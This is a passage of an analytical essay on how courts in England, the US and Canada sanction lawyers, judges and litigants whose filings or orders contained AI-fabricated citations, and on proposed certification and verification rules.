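Forey came close to facing contempt proceedings. The judges thought she had either included the fake cases deliberately or used AI and then lied about it in a signed statement. Either would be contempt, so the threshold for starting proceedings was met. They decided not to start them, partly because she was very junior and had already been referred to her regulator. They also pointed out that proceedings against Forey alone could not examine the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her work. They warned other lawyers not to treat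 the decision as a precedent.

### Johnson v. Dunn

American courts have held a careless researcher's supervisors and colleagues responsible mainly because their names were on the filing. Seven weeks after *Ayinde*, Judge Anna Manasco of the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama removed three lawyers from *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. Johnson's side found five false citations in two motions from Dunn's lawyers at the firm Butler Snow.

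Matthew Reeves, a partner, had got the citations from ChatGPT and added them to drafts by William Cranford. Cranford looked over the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He did not normally check citations that his superiors had added. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, was named on both motions. He did not read the first motion, but he scanned the second and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes. He explained that whoever added a citation in his group was expected to make sure it was accurate.

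Manasco could not use Rule 11, the federal rule on what a signature certifies, because it does not cover motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. She relied instead on the court's inherent power, which she could use to sanction the lawyers only if they had acted in bad faith or its equivalent. She found that the conduct of all three met that standard, even though two of them had not known that ChatGPT was used. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings. Cranford and Lunsford had made no effort to check whether their motions were true, though even a spot check would have exposed the fake citations.

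That is stricter than *Mata*, where Judge Castel found bad faith mostly in what the lawyers did after filing. Lunsford's later conduct also counted against him. Within hours of the order to explain the citations, he asked to be excused from the hearing. He also assured the court that Reeves had never before added a citation without validating it, but did not describe any checks by which he could have known this.

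Manasco publicly reprimanded the three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to disclose her ruling, according to the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. She considered reprimands and modest fines too weak a deterrent, particularly when a client knows what a lawyer did and keeps him on. The Alabama attorney general's office had told her that Lunsford was still its preferred lawyer, but she removed him from the case anyway.

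Manasco did not punish the firm. Since June 2023 Butler Snow had required its lawyers to get written permission to use AI tools for research and to check the results fully. After the errors came to light, it paid another firm to review the lawyers' earlier work. Twenty-eight lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabricated ones. Manasco also released two lawyers who were named on the motions but had not worked on them. Cranford had added one of the names by mistake.

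According to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025), Manasco cited the firm's repeated warnings as a reason why a fine and a reprimand were not enough for the three lawyers.

Butler Snow had also argued that real cases supported the points for which its lawyers had cited fake ones. Manasco called that pure luck and reasoned that leniency on that ground would tempt lawyers who already felt sure of the law to skip the check. Forey had used a similar defence in London, where someone compared her citations to a tin with the wrong label but the right contents, and it had failed too.

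### Lexos v. Overstock

Five lawyers put their names to two faulty briefs in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent case in the US District Court for the District of Kansas about cursor images on websites. One of them, Sandeep Seth, had asked ChatGPT to act as the judge and write an order in his client's favour, with supporting cases. He put the results into the briefs without checking them or telling his colleagues. Overstock's lawyers found the errors.

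Judge Julie Robinson held that all five had broken Rule 11. She applied an objective test of what a reasonable lawyer would have filed, so she did not need to find bad faith. Each signer had a duty to inquire into the law and could not delegate that duty to another lawyer, however experienced. She set the sanctions according to each lawyer's role, and Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports the fines.

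| Lawyer | Part in the briefs | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth, co-counsel from another firm | Wrote the faulty passages with ChatGPT | $5,000, loss of permission to appear in the case, and orders to report himself and file checking procedures |
| Christopher Joe, lead lawyer and head of his firm | Did not read them | $3,000 and an order to file checking procedures |
| Kenneth Kula, senior lawyer at Joe's firm | Did not read them | $3,000 |
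| David Cooper, local counsel | Read and filed them but checked no citations | $1,000 |
| Michael Doell, junior lawyer at Joe's firm | Drafted other passages and made small edits | None |

Robinson spared Doell because his superiors had put him in an impossible position. They had not asked him to review the substance of Seth's work, and Seth had 30 years' experience. Joe and Kula could easily have avoided trouble, she wrote, by not signing. Not signing may not always protect a lawyer, though. In an earlier Oklahoma case she listed, a judge fined a lawyer on the case $2,000 even though he or she had not signed the filing, while a signer who had failed to review it paid only $1,000.

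Cooper's mistake shows why an attentive reading is not enough. He had corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, but he read both briefs in full and saw nothing suspicious. A reader who looks up only the citations that seem odd is likely to miss the invented ones.

Joe's firm had banned AI, and he and Kula argued that they had no reason to suspect its use. But the ban did not apply to Seth, who worked elsewhere. Robinson told Joe to introduce procedures to ensure that the firm's citations were accurate, because a ban without training, enforcement or verification might not prevent a repeat. She quoted the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, which tells managers to set clear policies on AI and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to see that staff comply with their professional duties. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a federal court in California was more specific, saying that supervisors should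 at least read every pleading and check the citations.

### When the draft arrives late

Cooper was local counsel, a lawyer admitted to the local court who files documents for colleagues from elsewhere. He received the Kansas briefs on the day they were due. A Delaware lawyer in a similar position fared better in November 2026. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

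It seems fair to blame someone less if he had little time and admitted his fault, but Cooper had also apologized and still paid. If courts regularly excuse local counsel for late drafts, out-of-town lawyers can avoid a second check by sending their work late, and local counsel has less reason to insist on an earlier deadline. The Delaware judge limited that problem by finding the local lawyer in breach, though without ordering him to pay.

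### When the firm must answer too

Another Delaware court dealt with a firm's responsibility in *Leiske v. Kidd*, the case in which a lawyer, Richard Rollo, removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false descriptions in place. Rollo had at first blamed an oversight in a paralegal's check. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, replied that lawyers cannot meet their duty by relying on a paralegal, let alone an AI program. Because Delaware's version of Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible except in "exceptional circumstances", she ordered Rollo's firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to describe its AI policies, how it had told staff about them and what training it provided. The English judges had told firms to expect much the same questions.

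Brinsa reports that the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and that more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. Will accepted these safeguards as exceptional circumstances and did not penalize the firm. Rollo, who chaired its AI subcommittee, had to pay $2,500 himself. He had left the citation review to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities or rechecking the citations afterwards.

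Butler Snow and Rollo's firm both escaped punishment because they had taken precautions, even though those precautions failed. There is good reason for this, since a firm has less reason to train its staff if it will face the same sanction either way. But a firm can write a policy and run a course without anyone reading the cases cited in a particular brief. The English judges asked for measures that are "effective" as well as practical, which allows a court to ask whether anyone followed the policy.

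### Do more signers mean more checking?

Spreading the duty gives more people a reason to check. If five lawyers sign every brief and each independently checks half the briefs, about 97% of the briefs will get at least one check.

Each signer has less reason to check if the others might do it. A lawyer who thinks there is an 80% chance that a colleague will catch any error can expect his or her own check to be needed for only one error in five. If each of the five lawyers therefore checks less than about 13% of the time, the brief is less likely to be checked than if one lawyer had signed it and checked half the time. These numbers are illustrative, and real signers do not decide independently. In Alabama, Cranford and Lunsford both skipped the check partly because they trusted Reeves.

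The rulings contain several examples of this. Manasco concluded that the three Butler Snow lawyers had assumed either that the draft was true or that someone else would check it. Robinson blamed the Kansas lawyers for collectively failing to set up a system. The High Court's survey of foreign cases includes one from California in which lawyers at the large firm K&L Gates did not check research that others had sent them. When the judge questioned part of it, they removed the material he had identified but sent back a brief that still contained about half a dozen AI errors.

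However, these rulings cannot show how often shared responsibility works, because they omit errors that a second signer caught before filing. *Ayinde* records one partial success. Forey had cited nonexistent cases in another matter for the same law centre but could not attend the hearing. The barrister who replaced her, from different chambers, told the judge about these citations.

Punishing lawyers who merely trusted a colleague weakens the excuse that someone else would check, but if all five signers of a brief then read every case, the client may pay for the same work five times. It would be cheaper to make one person responsible for checking that the cases support the brief's claims, and to leave off the names of lawyers who have not read the brief. Butler Snow promised a procedure for confirming that every citation in a filing exists, is accurate and is relevant. Haringey Law Centre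 now requires its staff to check barristers' citations, and Cooper's firm is preparing a similar rule for its work as local counsel.

Rollo's brief shows the limits of this approach. He had assigned the check to two people, neither of them senior to him, and did not make sure they had done it properly. Assigning the check to a junior colleague also makes it easier to blame that person afterwards. In a case before the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a lawyer whose motion contained false citations admitted her wrongful reliance and fired her firm's junior attorney.

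## Opponents and judges as the second check: Noland v. Land of the Free

If everyone who signed a brief skips the check, the next people to read it are the opposing lawyers and the judge. Avianca's lawyers exposed the fake cases in *Mata*, and Overstock's lawyers found the errors in a Kansas case. In *Fletcher* and *Farris*, the judges noticed first. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in September 2025, a California court had to decide whether to compensate opponents who had not noticed the fabricated citations.

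### Twenty-one invented quotations

Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, sued two property owners for unpaid wages and commissions and lost before trial. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, appealed. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. His reply brief contained many more fabrications.

Most of the cases he quoted were real. He attributed a passage about repeated motions for summary judgment (requests to decide a case without a trial) to *Schimmel v. Levin*, which never mentions summary judgment. He quoted *Heckert v. MacDonald* on "frivolous litigation tactics", though neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in that decision. A few cases did not exist. Checking only whether each case existed would have caught those few but not the false quotations from real cases.

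Mostafavi had written the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and run the results through other AI programs to look for errors. He did not read the enhanced versions before filing them. He said he had not known that AI could invent legal authorities. The judges believed him but pointed out that the press had covered the problem for years and that the State Bar had published guidance on it in November 2023.

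The judges fined Noland's lawyer $10,000, payable to the court, and ordered him to give her a copy of the opinion. They could have dismissed the appeal, but they decided it because nothing suggested that Noland knew about the fabrications and because her opponents had already responded to her arguments. They ruled against her. Her opponents had not noticed, when they wrote their response, that nearly every quotation in her brief was invented.

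### What the refusal of fees establishes

California's appeals courts can make a lawyer who files a frivolous appeal compensate the other side, the court or both. Noland's opponents asked for all their legal fees. The judges refused because the opponents had filed no declaration of their fees and had not alerted the court to the fabrications, which they seemed to have learned of only from the court's order telling Mostafavi to explain himself.

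Law Sites' *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* suggested that *Noland* might be the first decision to touch on whether lawyers have a duty to detect and report an opponent's fake citations. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) told lawyers that fee awards might now be at risk.

The decision does not create a duty to check an opponent's citations. The judges cited no rule that required Noland's opponents to do so, and did not penalize them for failing to. They did withhold money that the opponents might otherwise have received, but said they had no doubt that such payments would be appropriate in some cases. The opinion ends by awarding the opponents their ordinary appellate costs, although Law Sites reported that the court refused costs as well as fees.

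It is also unclear how much the opponents' failure to notice the fakes mattered, since the missing declaration might have been reason enough to refuse. They had to pay for an answer to a frivolous appeal whether or not they spotted the fakes, so their failure to notice makes little sense as a reason if the aim is compensation. It makes more sense if the aim is to reward lawyers who help the court, which these lawyers had not done. Two months later, in *Schlichter v. Kennedy* (2025), the California Court of Appeal cited *Noland* on the filer's duty when it told another lawyer to explain why it should not sanction him for relying on fabricated authority.

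Lawyers who do find fake citations can recover tens of thousands of dollars. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered fake citations in their filing. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York awarded nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered another lawyer's AI errors. The lawyer who made the errors had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect from him directly.

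### Fake cases on both sides

In June 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, punished the lawyers on both sides. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the city over legal fees. The city's lawyers cited a nonexistent case in their motion for summary judgment, and Withers's lawyers cited two in their opposition. The city's side cited three more nonexistent cases in a separate argument about fees that the court had ordered the city's lawyers, rather than the city, to pay.

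Judge Sharion Aycock could not find the cases, and in December 2025 she ordered all four lawyers to explain. Until then, none of them had known that their own filings contained fake cases. Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, had used an AI research tool without checking its results, although her firm's policy required her to check them. Kathleen Wilson, who represented Withers, had drafted her filing with a program called First Drafts. Each had a local colleague who was named as a signer but had checked nothing. One of these colleagues, Mark McClinton, had previously let Williams put his signature on filings he had not read.

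A lawyer who writes a reply without AI will normally open the other side's main cases, if only to argue that they differ from the present one. Someone who has AI write the reply has less occasion to. If both sides work this way, they may exchange several briefs before anyone tries to open a fake case.

Aycock fined Williams $3,500, Wilson $2,500 and the two local lawyers $1,000 each. She removed all four from the case, referred them for discipline and barred Williams and Wilson from appearing in her court for two years. She found that each had broken Rule 11 by failing to verify the authorities in their own side's filings. She did not treat failing to catch the other side's fake authorities as a violation, so under *Withers*, as under *Noland*, the duty to verify falls on the people who file.

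The misconduct also affected the clients. Aycock cancelled a trial planned for March 2026 and gave both sides 60 days to find new lawyers. She accepted that this could cause hardship but thought the misconduct was serious enough to justify it.

A lawyer caught by a judge in one court may still file fake citations in another. In March 2026, two months after apologizing to Aycock, Wilson filed two documents with AI-generated fake authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case. The bankruptcy judge sanctioned her in April.

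### When the fake citation is in the ruling

Parties sometimes have to check the judge as well. Two federal judges withdrew rulings in the summer of 2025 after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors, and both later admitted that their staff had used AI.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. In *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, the legal-news writer Robinson (2026) reports the errors the appeals court listed in his order. The order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organizations that had never been parties, attributed to the law four phrases it does not contain, and relied on declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. The state's lawyers raised the errors two days after the order. Wingate replaced it, removed the original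 from public view and called the mistakes "clerical".

In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals ruled on June 30 in a securities case about the company CorMedix. He withdrew the ruling after defence lawyers listed apparent mistakes in a July 22 letter.

In October 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether AI had been involved. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had done research with ChatGPT, which his chambers did not allow. Both said that an early draft had gone onto the public docket by mistake, without the usual levels of review, and described new rules.

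| | Wingate | Neals |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on AI | None mentioned for staff | The ban, until then only spoken, is now in writing |
| Review | A second law clerk independently reviews every draft before the judge sees it | Tighter review at several levels |
| Citations | Staff print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft | Staff use citation-checking tools, as before, and verify the results |

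Requiring printed copies of the cases is a good way to check that they exist, because nobody can print a case that does not exist. It also lets the judge read each case and check whether it supports the claim it is cited for. Wingate needed such a rule sooner. According to Robinson, the corrected version of his order still cited a nonexistent Fourth Circuit case, which the news outlet Mississippi Today had publicly questioned in July 2025.

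Nimat Shahid asked a Georgia trial court to reopen her divorce because her husband had given notice of the case by publication without trying hard enough to find her. The court refused, in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited the same two cases in her own filing. Watkins (2025), writing for the state's Court of Appeals in *Shahid v. Esaam*, said that Lynch appeared to have prepared the order.

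Shahid pointed out the fake cases on appeal. Lynch did not respond to the point, and 11 of the 15 citations in her brief were fictitious or irrelevant. She used one of the fictitious cases to support a request that Shahid pay her fees. An appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law, but the judges held that the two nonexistent cases in the order were enough to rebut that presumption. They cancelled the order, required a new hearing and gave Lynch the maximum penalty of $2,500. They made no finding about who put the cases into the order and did not penalize the trial judge who issued it.

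### What happens to judges

None of these judges faced the fines or referrals that lawyers face. Rule 11 does not apply to a judge's own orders. An appeals court can correct the ruling. On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit cancelled a later injunction that Wingate had issued against the same law and also gave the case to another judge, but it imposed no sanction. It cited "extraordinarily grave errors", which included misreadings of Supreme Court decisions as well as the fabrications.

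One reason to treat judges differently is that they need to be able to rule against powerful parties without fearing a penalty for every mistake. Another is that a losing party can appeal. But a false citation in a ruling can do more harm than one in a brief. Wingate's order, for example, stopped a state from enforcing its law. Both judges said they removed their faulty rulings from public view partly to keep people from citing them in later cases.

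The two judges' explanations would probably not have excused a lawyer. Both said that a junior person had used AI and that the draft had not gone through review. Delaware's court rejected much the same account from Richard Rollo. Wingate himself wrote that it was his job to ensure that the cases in his orders were real.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent interim guidance to all federal judges and staff on July 31, 2025. It recommended that they independently verify everything AI produces and reminded them that they are accountable for work done with AI. The guidance gave general suggestions and left courts to consider defining which tasks staff may use AI for.

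The Queens Daily Eagle (2026), in *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors*, reports that State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill in November 2026 that would treat fabricated legal authority in a judge's order as misconduct. New York's Commission on Judicial Conduct would decide how far the judge was to blame, whether the fabrication had affected the outcome and whether to impose a sanction. Hinchey says it would be the first such law in the country and plans to press for it in the 2027 session. The question of judges' accountability is likely to come up again, since more than 60% of the federal judges who responded to a Northwestern University survey released in March had used at least one AI tool in their work, and about 22% used one weekly or daily.

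### Should opponents have to look?

The courts that Liu and colleagues cite consider opponents, judges and clerks equally badly placed to check citations. But judges and clerks have the harder task, because they would have to check both sides' filings in every case. Bloomberg Government quotes a judge in Laredo, Texas, who wrote that one of the country's busiest courts had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". In New York, a magistrate judge found five fake cases in a motion on a routine procedural matter, and then had to research how other courts had punished such conduct. Software may take over some of this work from clerks, but someone still has to read the cases.

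An opponent has only one other side to check, knows the dispute and wants to win. In all three rulings described above, a party or its lawyers pointed out errors in the judge's order. These examples are selective, because nobody can list the fake citations that every party missed, but they show that people with something to lose sometimes check for errors.

Large fee awards make the cost of checking an opponent's brief look easier to recover than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that a brief contains 23 quotations, each takes six minutes to look up, and the lawyer charges $300 an hour. The check costs $690. If one brief in 20 contains fabrications, finding one bad brief will cost $13,800 on average. A judge may award fees in that case but not in the other 19, where clients will have paid a total of $13,110 to confirm that the quotations were real. A lawyer who has to read the main cases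 anyway will spend less on the check.

A general duty to check would put that cost on every opponent, including self-represented litigants who cannot afford a commercial database. It might also encourage filers to rely on the other side, much as lawyers who sign a filing together rely on each other. Peer review raises a similar problem in science. Courts have better reason to pay opponents who find fabrications, as the judges in Illinois and New York did, than to punish those who do not. But neither side in *Withers* exposed the other's fake cases, despite the prospect of a fee award, and Aycock had to find them herself.

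## Certificates that the citations were checked

A court can also require filers to vouch for their citations before an opponent or judge has to look them up. Some judges require a certificate, a separate signed statement that someone has checked the citations or the AI-written text. Others have instead changed the rule on what an ordinary signature means. The Fifth Circuit proposed a certificate in late 2023 but decided against it.

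### The certificate the Fifth Circuit dropped

Lawyers who file in the Fifth Circuit already attach a certificate of compliance, and the court proposed adding a sentence about AI. According to Strench (2023), lawyers and self-represented litigants would have had to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft the document or that all the generated text, including citations and legal analysis, had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human". The court could have struck a document that broke the rule or sanctioned the filer.

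Judges, professors and lawyers sent thirteen comments. Many argued that existing rules already required accuracy, as Elrod recounted in *Fletcher*. An article in the Texas Lawbook made the same objection and added that the certificate might cause "satellite litigation", meaning side disputes about the certificate itself, such as whether approving a text meant reading the cases it cited. The court dropped the proposal and posted a notice reminding lawyers to review their filings.

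The court had concluded that existing rules were enough to deter misconduct. In February 2026, Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better" and cited 239 American cases involving lawyers. The increase is evidence against the court's conclusion, but it does not show that a certificate would have worked better, because lawyers were also using AI much more.

In *Fletcher*, a certificate would at least have saved the court some trouble. Heather Hersh admitted using AI only when the judges asked a second time. A certificate would have required her to answer on the day she filed, and a false answer would itself have been a violation. It is much less certain that signing one would have made her open the cases she cited.

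The Tenth Circuit, by contrast, made human review mandatory in November 2026 for all filings that use AI. In *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, Henderson (2026) calls this step unprecedented.

### Disclosing AI use

The Fifth Circuit's sentence combined disclosure (telling the court whether the filer used AI) with certification (vouching for the result). Some New York judges have required both. Justice Peter Weinmann told filers to name the program, identify the passages it produced and certify that they were accurate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). Justice Grace Hanlon required filers to disclose AI use and state that they had verified all citations. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes another New York court that required anyone using generative AI to sign a certificate of independent review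 and said it would strike filings that lacked one.

Disclosure helps a busy judge decide which briefs to check first only if lawyers who skip verification also disclose their AI use, and they have the least reason to. If filers disclose AI use in 30% of briefs, a law clerk could check only those. But a careful lawyer is likely to both disclose the AI use and verify the citations, so the clerk may end up rechecking the safest briefs.

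Disclosure also becomes less informative as more people use AI. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged AI-generated text in about 1% of those from 2023 and about 18% of those from 2026. Legal research databases now have AI built in. If most lawyers have to disclose AI use in every brief, the disclosures will hardly help a judge decide which briefs to check.

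The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) created Part 161 of the court rules, which took effect on June 1. Under its policy, filers may use AI and should not have to disclose it, because their duties to the court are the same either way. The order encourages judges who want an AI rule to adopt a model version, but does not expressly cancel individual judges' existing rules.

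Florida went further in its Supreme Court's *In re Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), in which Chief Justice Carlos Muñiz barred courts from requiring disclosure or certification, starting June 15. Several of the state's judicial circuits had required both, each in its own way. Muñiz called their orders reasonable but objected to the patchwork they had created. Courts may still teach people about AI and warn them about sanctions.

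### What filers now have to promise

The Supreme Court of Florida replaced the local orders with a statewide rule by amending Rule 2.515, which lists what a person represents to the court by signing a filing. The court amended the rule without first inviting comments and accepted them until August 11, after the amendment had taken effect.

Texas would also change what an ordinary signature means. In its *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), the Supreme Court of Texas proposed new wording for trial courts and a similar rule for appeals. The court expected both to take effect on October 1, but Demir, writing after that date, still described the change as a proposal.

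In August 2025, California's supreme court asked the State Bar to consider putting its AI guidance into the binding rules of professional conduct. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment to the rule on candor, which forbids lawyers from misleading a court. A second round of public comment closed on August 6.

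Ontario's *Rules of Civil Procedure* (1990) require a signed certificate in every factum, the written argument a party files before a hearing. The requirement took effect on December 1, 2024, according to Mondaq's *Amendments to Regulation 194*.

| Rule | Key wording | What it covers | Separate from the ordinary signature? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human" | AI use, and the accuracy of AI-written text | Yes | Dropped |
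| New York model rule | no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material" | Existence, in papers prepared with AI | No | Available since June 1, 2026, to judges who choose to adopt it |
| Florida | authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | Existence and accurate citation, in all filings | No | In force since June 15, 2026 |
| Texas | citations, quotations and holdings "are not fabricated" | Existence, accuracy and some support, in all filings | No | Proposed in June 2026 |
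| California | no authority "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context" | Existence, accuracy and support, with or without AI | No signed statement, but a duty on lawyers | Proposed, with comments closed in August 2026 |
| Ontario | "satisfied as to the authenticity of every authority cited" | Existence, in all factums | Yes | In force since December 1, 2024 |

In June 2026, Connecticut's state judges adopted a requirement that lawyers and self-represented litigants independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces. Those who don't may lose the case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

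### A true certificate on a false brief

A promise that the cases exist does not cover misrepresentation of real sources, which occurred in about 42% of the court matters that Demir counted. Most of Hersh's fabricated quotations were attributed to real decisions, so she could probably have signed Ontario's certificate truthfully.

Florida's wording covers more, but it is unclear how much more. A judge could read "accurately cited" to mean only that the name, number and page are right, or also that the case says what it is cited for. Neither the opinion nor the court's commentary on the rule settles the question.

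The Texas proposal covers quotations and holdings (what a court decided) as well as citations. Steven Howe's brief in *Farris* said that the Sixth Circuit had reversed a finding it had in fact upheld. A court could treat that as a fabricated holding under the Texas wording. The version for appeals also covers references to the case record. An explanatory comment excludes disputes over how to interpret or apply an existing authority, which protects a lawyer who reads a real case generously. Courts would still have to decide when a generous reading becomes an invented holding.

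California's comment is the broadest. Its phrase "taken out of context" covers an accurate quotation used misleadingly, which is detectable only by reading the surrounding text. But the comment applies only to lawyers, and it does not require them to state in each filing that they have done the check. Other proposed comments would require lawyers to verify authorities they cite to clients, and would require managers to take reasonable steps to set internal policies on AI.

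None of these promises would reveal what a brief leaves out. An AI tool may omit the decision that controls the case, and Williams points out that nothing in its text will show the gap. The lawyer has to redo the research to find it. Williams cites a New York judge who considers this a major problem in AI-generated filings, which often omit binding rulings.

### An inquiry or a guarantee

Under federal Rule 11, signers vouch for the law in a filing to the best of their knowledge and belief after a reasonable inquiry. Florida's rule has a similar qualification for the general merits of a filing, but its new clause on citations has none, so a signer who carefully checks 50 cases and misses one invented citation has still made a false representation. The judge does not have to impose a sanction, and must give the signer notice and a chance to be heard before imposing one.

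In New York's federal courts, a judge who finds a fake case without help from the opponent usually needs evidence of bad faith to punish the lawyer. Florida's rule could close this gap in the federal rule, because it lets a judge act without a motion from a party and its text does not mention bad faith. Possible sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, so the rule's effect will depend largely on how judges treat an honest mistake.

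The Texas court drafted more limits. Its judges would have to presume good faith and keep any sanction proportionate. Before dismissing a case, striking a filing or holding someone in contempt, they would have to try a lesser sanction or explain why it would not be enough.

A certificate's wording also affects how easily a judge can prove that it was false. The Texas signer would state that he or she "verified" the filing's accuracy. Verifying is an act, so a lawyer who opened none of the cases would know the statement was false. Ontario's signer only has to be "satisfied" that the authorities are authentic. Peter LoDuca, who signed the filing in *Mata* without looking up the cases, could perhaps have said that honestly, because he trusted his colleague.

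### Would a signature make anyone check?

A certificate may alert people to a duty they had forgotten or never knew about. A lawyer who has to sign a sentence about citations just before filing may also realize that nobody has checked them. A separate statement seems more likely to have these effects than a rule that changes what the usual signature means, because the filer at least sees the statement. Someone who signs a Florida brief as before may never read the amended rule.

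The pause probably won't last. Law firms reuse templates, and once the certificate is in the template, it will appear in every brief whether or not anyone has read the cases. LoDuca had already certified that he had made a reasonable inquiry when he signed under Rule 11, and a lawyer who signs that without thinking can sign a citation certificate the same way.

Research on signed honesty statements gives courts little to rely on. The best-known study, *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* by Shu, Mazar, Gino and colleagues (2012), reported that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. In 2020 the original researchers and two others published six experiments that found no such effect. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after outside researchers found strong evidence that someone had fabricated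 the data for one of its experiments, which was about the mileage customers reported to a car insurer.

The failed replications concern where people sign, so they do not show that signing is useless. The experiments also involved people who knew the truth and were tempted to lie about it, whereas a lawyer who has not opened the cases usually does not know that the citations are false. A certificate would help that lawyer only if it prompted them to check the cases, which honesty experiments do not measure.

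The New York, Florida and Texas orders cite no study comparing error rates in courts with and without such a rule. Charlotin's database cannot be used for this comparison because it contains only the errors that judges noticed and wrote about. A certificate might lead judges to look harder, which could raise the count even if filers were making fewer errors. Researchers could check every citation in random samples of Florida filings from before and after June 15. The statewide rule replaced local certificates in some circuits that day, while other circuits had none to replace.

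Williams criticizes the New York rules for a related reason. The model rule expects anyone who uses an AI tool to understand its "capabilities and limitations", but existing studies measure only how often particular tools failed at one point in time, not how serious the errors were or how easily a reviewer would notice them. Williams argues that courts and bar associations have filled the gap with procedures such as training, checklists and review. That criticism applies less to citations, which Williams accepts are well defined and can be checked with adequate tools. Most of those tools are commercial products, though.

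### The same promise without a lawyer

The rules in New York, Florida and Connecticut apply to self-represented litigants as well as lawyers, and the Texas rule would too. Ontario's certificate refers only to a party's lawyer. In June 2026 self-represented litigants accounted for about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database, according to UNC Law Library. A rule that covered only lawyers would therefore miss most of those cases.

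Many of these people have no realistic alternative to AI. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems. A chatbot can make an incoherent filing readable, but it can also add a case that does not exist. There seems to be no research on whether people without legal training can judge the quality of AI-written legal text.

Under New York's interim AI policy for judges and court employees, general-purpose AI tools are unsuitable for legal research and writing because they may invent citations. A litigant who cannot afford a lawyer may have only such a tool, but must still certify that the paper they file contains no fabricated material if the judge has adopted the model rule.

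A reminder could help self-represented litigants more than lawyers, since courts have found that many of these litigants do not know AI can invent cases. But by the time they see a certificate at filing, they may have built their whole argument around a fake case and have only hours until the deadline. Liu and colleagues recommend that courts add guidance on AI and citation checking to the resources they already offer people without lawyers. They warn that if courts only raise sanctions, these litigants may give up on AI while professionals keep its benefits.

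### Where a filer can look

The promise is much easier to keep in Canada, where the law societies maintain a free database of judgments, CanLII, through a non-profit organization. Its coverage since 2001 is generally complete. The Canadian tribunal that called checking a case a simple search could therefore assume that anyone with an internet connection could do it.

For Ontario's certificate, the court presumes that an authority is authentic if it appears on CanLII, a court or government website, or in a commercial publisher's collection, unless there is evidence against it. Electronic factums must also link each citation to the published text if a free site carries it. If none does, the filer normally has to supply a copy. These rules make it hard to cite an invented case, because there is no published text to link to or supply, and the links let a judge open the real cases directly. The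 links may well be a better safeguard than the signature, which a lawyer can give out of habit.

The United States has no free service as complete as CanLII. Court opinions are in the public domain, but PACER, the official system for federal court records, charges by the page. CourtListener is free but incomplete, and it does not show whether a later decision has overturned a case. Some opinions on free sites also lack the official page numbers, so a filer may find the right case but be unable to confirm the cited page.

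These gaps are large enough to cause trouble in an ordinary brief. About 10% of the citations that Liu and colleagues took from appeal briefs written before ChatGPT had no match in CourtListener. At that rate, if citations are independent, a brief with ten real citations has about a 65% chance of including at least one that the free lookup cannot find. Self-represented litigants may cite different kinds of cases, so the figure is only a rough guide.

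If a database search doesn't find a case, the litigant can't tell whether the AI invented it or the database lacks it. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can usually find out in a minute, but someone without one may have to pay for a search, find a law library that offers access, or leave out a real case that might have helped.

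## Journals that hold authors responsible

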